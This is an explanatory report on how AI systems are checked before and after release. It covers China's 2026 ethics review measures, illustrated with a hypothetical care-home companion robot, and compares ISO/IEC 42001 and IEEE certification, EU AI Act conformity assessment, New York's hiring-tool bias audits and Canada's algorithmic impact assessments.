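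The reviewers concentrate on six criteria. The questions about the robot are illustrations.

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine | A question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks | Would more visits from volunteers help residents as much, with less risk? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; design; measures against bias and exploitation | Does it understand residents who speak a regional dialect? |
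| Controllability and trustworthiness | Performance in unusual conditions; users' control; monitoring and emergency plans | Can a resident with arthritis stop it? |
| Transparency | What the developer discloses about purpose, workings and risks | Do families know that it decides when to start a conversation? |
| Accountability | Logs of data, algorithms and models; staff qualifications | Could an investigator find out why it ignored a fall? |
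| Privacy | Protection of data from collection to use | Did the people in the recordings agree to this use? |

None of the criteria has a pass mark. If the company reports that the robot understands 70 per cent of what dialect speakers say, the reviewers have to decide whether that is enough.

Ethics committees normally have 30 calendar days from accepting an application to approve it, refuse it, or require changes and another review, but they can extend this period in complicated cases. Geopolitechs translates the third outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text of the measures requires a new review after the changes. A company that relied on the translation might start work too soon.

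In this example, the reviewers send the plan back for two reasons. Some of the people in the recordings had dementia and may not have understood what they were agreeing to, and the emergency plan does not cover what will happen when the company takes the robots away after eight weeks. The company has three working days to object. If its grounds are good enough, the centre must decide again within seven working days.

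Appeals go to the body that made the original decision, so they are better at correcting oversights than prejudice. Only applicants can appeal. A resident's daughter who thought the centre should have refused could report a breach of the rules, but could not appeal an approval that followed them.

Two or more committee members can conduct a *simplified review* when a project poses no more risk than everyday life, when the change to an approved plan is small, or when a project due for a follow-up review has not changed much. If any reviewer objects or the reviewers disagree, the case goes to a full review.

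A small change qualifies only if it doesn't increase the ratio of risk to benefit. This test is slightly odd because a change that doubled both risk and benefit would leave the ratio unchanged and so pass. For example, letting the robot talk at night might comfort twice as many residents and make twice as many dependent on it. A careful committee would treat that as more than a small change and hold a full meeting.

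Reviewers should generally finish an *emergency review*, which is for events such as an epidemic, within 72 hours. If the project also needs a second review by experts, the first review should take no more than 36 hours.

### The second review by experts

Projects on a government list need this second review. The list, which the ministries can change, covers the development of:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
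- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

Duan and colleagues think a companion robot with a body may fall under the first entry because it affects people's emotions. This is plausible but uncertain, because the list doesn't define "human–machine integration", which could mean a closer connection, such as a brain implant. The company would be wise to ask before it starts.

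If the robot is on the list, the company first has to pass the service centre's review and then apply to the provincial authorities for a second review. State-owned companies under the central government, and institutions attached directly to central bodies, apply instead to the national department responsible for them. A group of experts checks whether the centre's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules, and reports within 30 days. The authorities may delegate this work to a service centre, but not the one that did the first review. The first centre then makes the final decision, based on the experts' opinion.

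The robot's timetable might look like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The service centre accepts the application |
| 24 | It requires changes and another review |
| 45 | The company submits a new plan |
| 66 | The plan passes the first review |
| 70 | The company applies for the expert review |
| 98 | The experts report |
| 101 | The centre approves the project |
| About 280 | The first follow-up review is due |

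Every review in this timetable meets its 30-day limit, but the company still waits more than three months. That delay seems reasonable for a robot that will live with frail people, but it would be hard on a small team that changes its plans every two weeks and must decide each time whether the change is small.

The measures allow an exemption from the expert review if the activity is already subject to registration, filing or approval under other AI rules, such as those on generative AI, and those rules cover ethics. The first review is still required. In its explanation of the measures, the ministry describes the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

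This exemption could remove much of the list's effect on systems that mobilise opinion. Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a service with that ability must already file details with the internet regulator, and it may do so up to ten working days after launch. If officials accepted such a filing as covering ethics, they might check the system only after the public had begun using it, instead of having experts review it before development. Officials could avoid this by accepting only checks they had completed before the project began.

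Timing also matters for the robot. Duan and colleagues give the example of a human-like AI service whose provider has completed a safety assessment and an algorithm filing that cover ethics, but a company only starting development will usually have neither.

### What research ethics committees see and miss

A university research ethics committee reviewing the robot trial would look closely at how the company recruits residents, what information the consent form gives them, and whether they can withdraw without losing any care. The committee is well placed to protect the 40 residents because it knows who they are and what will happen to them.

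An ethics committee is much less able to protect people who later buy the robot than people who take part in its trial. Under US federal rules on human research, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve a safe eight-week trial without asking whether thousands of people should live with the robot for years. China's criteria are broader, since they cover social value and the application submitted for review includes the expected uses and users.

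Research committees can also miss company projects. In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this would affect what they posted. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and analyse the results. The university's review board decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data. Under China's measures, a company is responsible for reviewing its own research even if no university is involved.

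However, a wider remit does not give the reviewers better evidence. If one in 100 owners will become so attached to the robot that they stop seeing their friends, a trial with 40 residents will probably include no such person (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), but among 20,000 buyers there will be about 200.

Follow-up reviews are meant to deal with problems that appear later. The project leader must report changes in risk, and reviewers normally review the project again at least every 12 months, or every six if it is on the list. They can suspend or end the project. But the measures are mainly about research and development, and they don't make clear whether these reviews continue after the development project ends and the robot is on sale. The later reviews are the most likely to reveal dependence, so the service centre should make them a condition of approval.

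### How consistent committees are

Committees can reach very different decisions about the same plan. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for an observational study at 43 American veterans' clinics. They had designed it to qualify for a quick review, which ten sites granted. Another 31 required a full review, one exempted the study from review and one rejected it as too risky.

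Some variation is justified, because a leading hospital may be able to control a risk that another hospital cannot. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University makes this argument in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), a collection of interviews about AI and medical ethics. But the American study was observational and low-risk, so local differences can hardly explain why one site exempted it and another refused it.

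Liu also says that the competence of China's committees is uneven, and that a committee without a specialist in the field should at least hire an independent adviser. The measures let organisations working together on a project recognise one another's reviews. This would save the robot company time if it tested in several care homes, but a review for a home with a nurse on duty all night may not suit one with only a caretaker. Liu suggests that where the risk is substantial, two committee members at each new site should at least check the plan and the consent form. This would take little time and could reveal that a home has no night nurse.

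Inconsistency becomes more serious if applicants can choose their reviewers. Suppose each service centre has a one-in-five chance of wrongly approving a bad plan. If a company could apply to three centres in turn, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would approve the plan would be nearly even (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). The 2026 measures do not expressly forbid a company from trying another centre after a refusal. Requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals would help.

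Software could remove some of the more trivial differences. Liu Yao, who manages research at a hospital in Anhui province, told Zhang that AI can already check an application for missing or contradictory information, such as a participant count of 20 in the plan and 200 in the consent form. Liu Yao would leave decisions about risk and benefit to the committee, with AI as an assistant.

It is also easier to study whether committees decide consistently than whether they protect people. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American review boards and concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well the boards protect participants. A refused project does no harm whether or not it would have been dangerous, so it is hard to tell from a committee's refusals whether it is wise or timid.

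### The 2026 pilot programme

On 9 May, the ministry announced a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services in provinces and other regions that already have national zones for AI innovation. The ministry's reasons included algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each region had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities, and the pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November.

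*MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the pilot's tasks. The regions were to write local rules, set up committees and service centres, test the review procedure on real projects, and build a network for sharing risk warnings. Provincial authorities had to organise at least three expert reviews. The whole programme was to produce more than five standards and a database of ethical risk cases.

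Few results are available so far. On 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities, but the Red Star News article reporting this gives no numbers or findings (Hu Yiwen, 2026). The pilot ended only days ago, and the cities still have to submit their summary reports.

The targets mostly measure activity, so a city could set up a centre, complete its reviews and help to write a standard without showing that any robot or hiring program became less harmful. Regions that do well will receive publicity, funding and favourable policies, so they have a reason to report success. Three expert reviews in a province would be enough to show that a form is confusing, but far too few to show whether the experts judge consistently.

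The ministry could learn much more by sending the same ten applications to every pilot city, including a few with serious faults planted in them, and comparing the decisions. This would show how often the cities disagree and how many of the planted faults each one finds. The experiment would be cheap because the committees already exist and nobody would have to build the robots.

### Favourable and critical readings

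Most published Chinese comment on the measures is favourable. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the industrial and information technology sector, calls them an important extension and refinement of the country's system. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) cites Wu Qi of the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, as saying that they turn principles into institutional oversight from start to finish. Wu's description of the design is fair, since a developer now has a form to complete, a deadline for an answer and a body that can stop the work.

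Geopolitechs compares the continuing reviews with the regulation of medicines, but this is too generous for most projects. An AI company's own committee can approve any project that is not on the list, whereas a drug company cannot approve its own drug. The measures require organisations to protect the committee's independence, but the company still provides the committee's staff, office and budget. European conformity assessment also lets many providers check themselves, so the problem is not unique to China.

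According to Zhu, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University wants a system that encourages innovation and accepts failure. This makes sense for outside reviewers. A service centre will refuse too many projects if people blame it for every approved project that goes wrong but never for refusing a useful one. A company's own committee is more likely to approve too many, because its members' colleagues want the product to launch.

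Enforcement is another weakness. As SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out, the measures set no penalties of their own. They leave punishment to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The authorities also learn of ordinary projects mainly through the committees' annual reports. Only projects on the list have to be registered individually, and the measures don't require the government to publish the register.

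The sharpest criticism is political. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft. Its translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the reviews as a way to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". This description fits the review of a companion robot poorly, and little in the six criteria would surprise a European ethics committee.

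It fits the second entry on the list much better. The list does not distinguish between an app that mobilises public opinion by flooding a city with false rumours and one that does so by helping tenants organise a protest. The measures also include public order among the interests that reviewers must protect. A committee could therefore use the same power to stop a manipulative system or lawful criticism of the government.

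Supporters and critics both want more precise criteria. Wei calls for measurable technical indicators. Liu Yin reported that the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said ethical principles are hard to put into practice because they lack concrete yardsticks. Jiang was speaking in late November at the founding conference of China's first national society for the ethics of science and technology.

Some questions about the robot could have numerical answers, such as how often it misunderstands a dialect or fails to detect a fall. The ministry could set limits for these that every committee could apply. No indicator will settle whether company for one resident justifies dependence in another. Committees could publish their reasons for decisions on such questions, so that later committees could follow an earlier decision or explain why their case is different. The pilot's database of risk cases would be a good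 place to keep these reasons.

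## Certification and audit, and whether they change anything

Certifiers, auditors and regulators examine a company or product that already exists, whereas an ethics committee examines a plan. The value of their approval depends on who they are and what they examined. The maker of an AI system could face four kinds of check.

| Checker | What the checker does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Tests the system and reviews its own file | The people who know the system best, and who want to sell it, think it is acceptable |
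| A certifier that the maker hires | Compares the company or the system with a published standard | The sample that the certifier examined met the standard |
| A *notified body*, which a government designates to assess products under EU law | Assesses certain products before sale and can refuse a certificate that the law requires | The product met the legal requirements at that time |
| A regulator | Investigates after sale, often because of a complaint | The regulator found no breach in what it examined |

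The maker of a system can read all of its code but profits if the system passes. A regulator has no commercial interest in the result but may not know about the system until someone complains. A certifier's clients pay for its work and can switch to another certifier, although IEC (2025) classes the certification of AI management as a "third-party" activity. Manufacturers also pay notified bodies, but a government can withdraw a notified body's designation.

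### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an outside auditor that it manages its AI work in an orderly way. The auditor reads the policies, interviews staff and follows a sample of projects through the records. Auditors return at least once a year until the certificate expires after three years.

The certificate covers the organisation's management, not its products. Suppose a company finds that its hiring program shortlists women at 0.7 times the rate for men. Its managers discuss the figure, accept it and record their reasons. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and that the right people saw the result and followed company policy. The company could keep its certificate while the program continued to shortlist women at the lower rate.

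Sampling further limits what the certificate can show. If a company has handled one of its 40 AI systems badly and the auditor examines five at random, there is only a one-in-eight chance that the sample includes the bad one. The general rules for management certification also forbid clients to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, because people could think the product itself had been certified. A robot maker can mention its certificate on its website but can't print the mark on the robot's box.

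In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. An auditor who has spent 20 years on factory quality records might accept a bias test without noticing that the test data included almost no applicants over 50.

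ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so certifiers worked for about a year and a half without the rules in ISO/IEC 42006. A certificate from 2024 may be sound, but a buyer should ask whether anyone has since assessed the certifier against those rules.

### IEEE CertifAIEd

The IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, comes closer to judging a product. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists four criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A trained assessor examines a particular system against them, and the company submits the assessment to the IEEE, which decides whether to issue the mark. The programme also certifies individual professionals, so a buyer needs to check whether a supplier's "CertifAIEd" refers to its software or to an employee.

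The IEEE calls this certification "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI", which is a broad claim for an assessment based on four criteria. A care robot could explain itself clearly, keep good logs, treat every resident alike and protect their data, and still leave one resident so attached to it that he stops seeing his friends.

The City of Vienna was an early holder of the mark, but outsiders can learn little from a list of holders about how demanding the programme is. They would need to know how many systems failed, or changed to pass.

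### Conformity routes under the EU AI Act

A high-risk AI system will need a conformity assessment before anyone sells it in the European Union. For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A CE mark on a hiring program will therefore mean that its provider has declared it compliant.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Start date |
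|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, education, credit and most other high-risk uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
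| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | Matching AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

Under the AI Act, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law covering the product requires outside assessment. If the AI in a surgical robot meets both conditions, the robot's maker has one assessment covering both medical safety and the AI requirements. The notified body that already inspects the maker's devices can also assess the AI if it has shown the necessary competence, but it must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

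Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it fully follows harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements. Under the same paragraph, however, including high-risk AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. The two rules are hard to reconcile while most of the AI standards don't exist, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment.

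Assessment is simpler for machinery, where EUROGIP concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Manufacturers cannot always assess their own products, however, because the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. This rule would cover a system that learns to recognise when a worker is too close to a robot arm, but not an ordinary light curtain that stops the arm.

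The amendments postponed the start date for stand-alone systems by 16 months and the date for products by 12. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only gained time. The delay may still be too short. If CEN publishes its risk management standard in March 2027, as forecast, providers of hiring programs will have about eight months to apply it, less the time the Commission takes to cite it.

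Many systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring program on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the program without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a biased design, since a thorough repair could make the whole Act apply to that product.

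### What providers can rely on in the meantime

The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. In late October 2026, EN 18286 on quality management was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, so providers had no presumption of conformity for accuracy, data quality or risk management.

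For those matters, a provider might use a draft such as prEN 18228 as a guide, or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that someone has reviewed how it is managed, but a regulator need not accept either. The Commission can adopt *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Until machinery has its own AI standards, machinery makers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

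A provider working without standards should record why it chose each test and limit. If a regulator later disagrees with a choice, the recorded reasons will be a better defence than a certificate that covers something else.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software for longer than any other jurisdiction. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its published ratios are very low.

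For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in October and November 2023. The students searched as a diligent job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers with no audit report were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer may therefore need no audit even though another employer with identical software does, because its recruiters give the score slightly less weight. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give a score, so a missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, has one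 that falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent to applicants. Neither limitation comes close to explaining why the students found so few reports.

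In the reports they did find, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning level. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The study drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime.

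In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection, made up of every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, even though it looks worse, because one audit contains many ratios. If one ratio in 20 is below 0.8, an audit with 14 independent ratios has about an even chance of including at least one below 0.8 (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

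Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

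Suppose a program selects 40 per cent of men and 190 of 500 women, or 38 per cent. The impact ratio for women is 0.95, which is close to parity. If another 200 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio could be as low as 0.68 or as high as 1.39, depending on how many of them the program selected. Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

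Some audits had almost no connection to real hiring. The law allows test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit like that can't detect discrimination, because the scores didn't come from the program being audited.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose a program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The pooled rate is 40 per cent for both sexes, although the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6 for each kind of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from those for a single position, and recommends measuring each position separately.

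The rules leave much to the auditor, which is part of the problem. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors largely decide how to gain access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For tools that give scores, the law does specify the measure, which is the share of each group scoring above the median. This measure suits an employer who interviews the top half of applicants but is of little use for one who interviews the top 5 per cent.

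### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. To complain, a rejected applicant had to suspect a hiring tool and then get through to the department, so the number of complaints doesn't measure how many people had reason to complain.

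The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Nobody had yet ruled on these, but the gap is too large for differences of opinion to explain. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

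None of this research shows whether the law has made hiring fairer, because it examines only documents, and an employer could publish an excellent report without changing any hiring decisions. A better test would be to send employers inside and outside the city applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, before and after those employers adopt audited tools. The city could still do this when it extends or tightens the law, provided researchers start before the change.

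### Canada's impact assessments

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments that want to automate an administrative decision have had to assess the system themselves by completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about its design, data and effects. The weighted answers add up to an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. Adopting them does not lower the level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and only a new assessment can do so.

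Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, and that it came from the Treasury Board, which set the rules. The Treasury Board has since revised the questions and scoring several times (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Higher-impact systems also need a peer review, and the Government of Canada (2025) has issued a guide to make those reviews more consistent.

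Critics have objected to how little a completed form explains. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that assessed employee reviews and found yes-or-no questions with little discussion of why the system might do harm. An official can tick "yes" for "The algorithmic process will be difficult to interpret or explain" without saying what the difficulty is.

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort overseas applications for temporary visas by risk, which affects how officers handle them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's assessment of the software, and its peer review, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents described safeguards and limited effects. The applicants, who could not see how officers reached their decisions, swapped timelines and guessed at the rules from one another's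 results.

Waiting also harmed applicants in ways the assessment had not adequately captured. A form about whether a decision is fair can easily leave out the months a couple spends apart waiting for it. But people who post on Reddit are probably more worried or frustrated than those who quietly receive a visa, and they can't tell whether the software, a missing document or a shortage of staff delayed them. The study is good evidence that disclosure did not give these applicants a usable explanation, but it does not show that the sorting was unfair.

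In November 2025 the government also published a register of the AI systems it uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems served internal purposes. The entries describe what the technology does but reveal little about the staff who use it, their training or how they deal with uncertain results. The paper calls this "visibility without contestability". A citizen can learn that a department has a system but not whether a human may overrule it, which she would need to know before appealing.

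### What checking costs

There is less evidence about costs than about compliance. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the price in total. The Commission wanted the law passed, and it made these forecasts years before anyone had written the standards.

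In New York, the result of an audit may matter more to an employer than the fee. The fine for not publishing an audit can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose an audit shows a ratio of 0.6, and publishing it would create a 5 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million. The expected cost of publishing is $250,000. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the city will notice the missing report and impose a full year's fine, the expected cost of withholding it is about $11,000. These probabilities are invented, but as long as enforcement is weak, employers have a financial incentive to publish only good results.

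### Cover for harmful products, or records to challenge

Critics say that certificates and audits make harmful products easier to sell. In New York, for example, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor there declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

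In a much graver case, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The certificate for PIP's quality system had helped make a dangerous product look safe, and a certificate for an AI management system could do the same.

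Defenders reply that a flawed record is better than none, because someone can challenge it. In the PIP case, a woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that its inspectors would have discovered the wrong silicone if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In New York, the Comptroller could find 17 potential problems only because employers had published the audits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer in Canada who reads the published assessments to understand systems that influence his clients' cases.

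The reply works much better for some records than for others. New York's audits are public and contain numbers that a critic can recalculate. The report behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally stays between the company and its certifier, so a rejected job applicant learns only that the company is certified and has no findings to dispute. The EU's files fall in between. Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market regulator when they need them for their work. An applicant has no right to demand the file herself, but she can complain to one of these bodies.

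Companies may also respond to the threat of a challenge by keeping their records confidential. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits, which lawyers conduct in confidence and opponents in a lawsuit usually can't obtain. The advice is sensible for employers, and some will use the review to find and fix real faults. But the public record will then contain only the corrected version and won't show how many applicants the faults affected.

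The criticism that certification gives cover seems right when the public can't see the evidence behind a certificate, but the reply seems right about published audits that somebody competent checks. Changing who pays the checker would help in both cases. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

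New York could try this with hiring tools by charging employers a fee and choosing the auditors itself. The repeat checks would be harder to arrange. An engineer can recheck a chimney with a second probe, but a second bias auditor would need the employer or its software supplier to hand over the same applicants' data.
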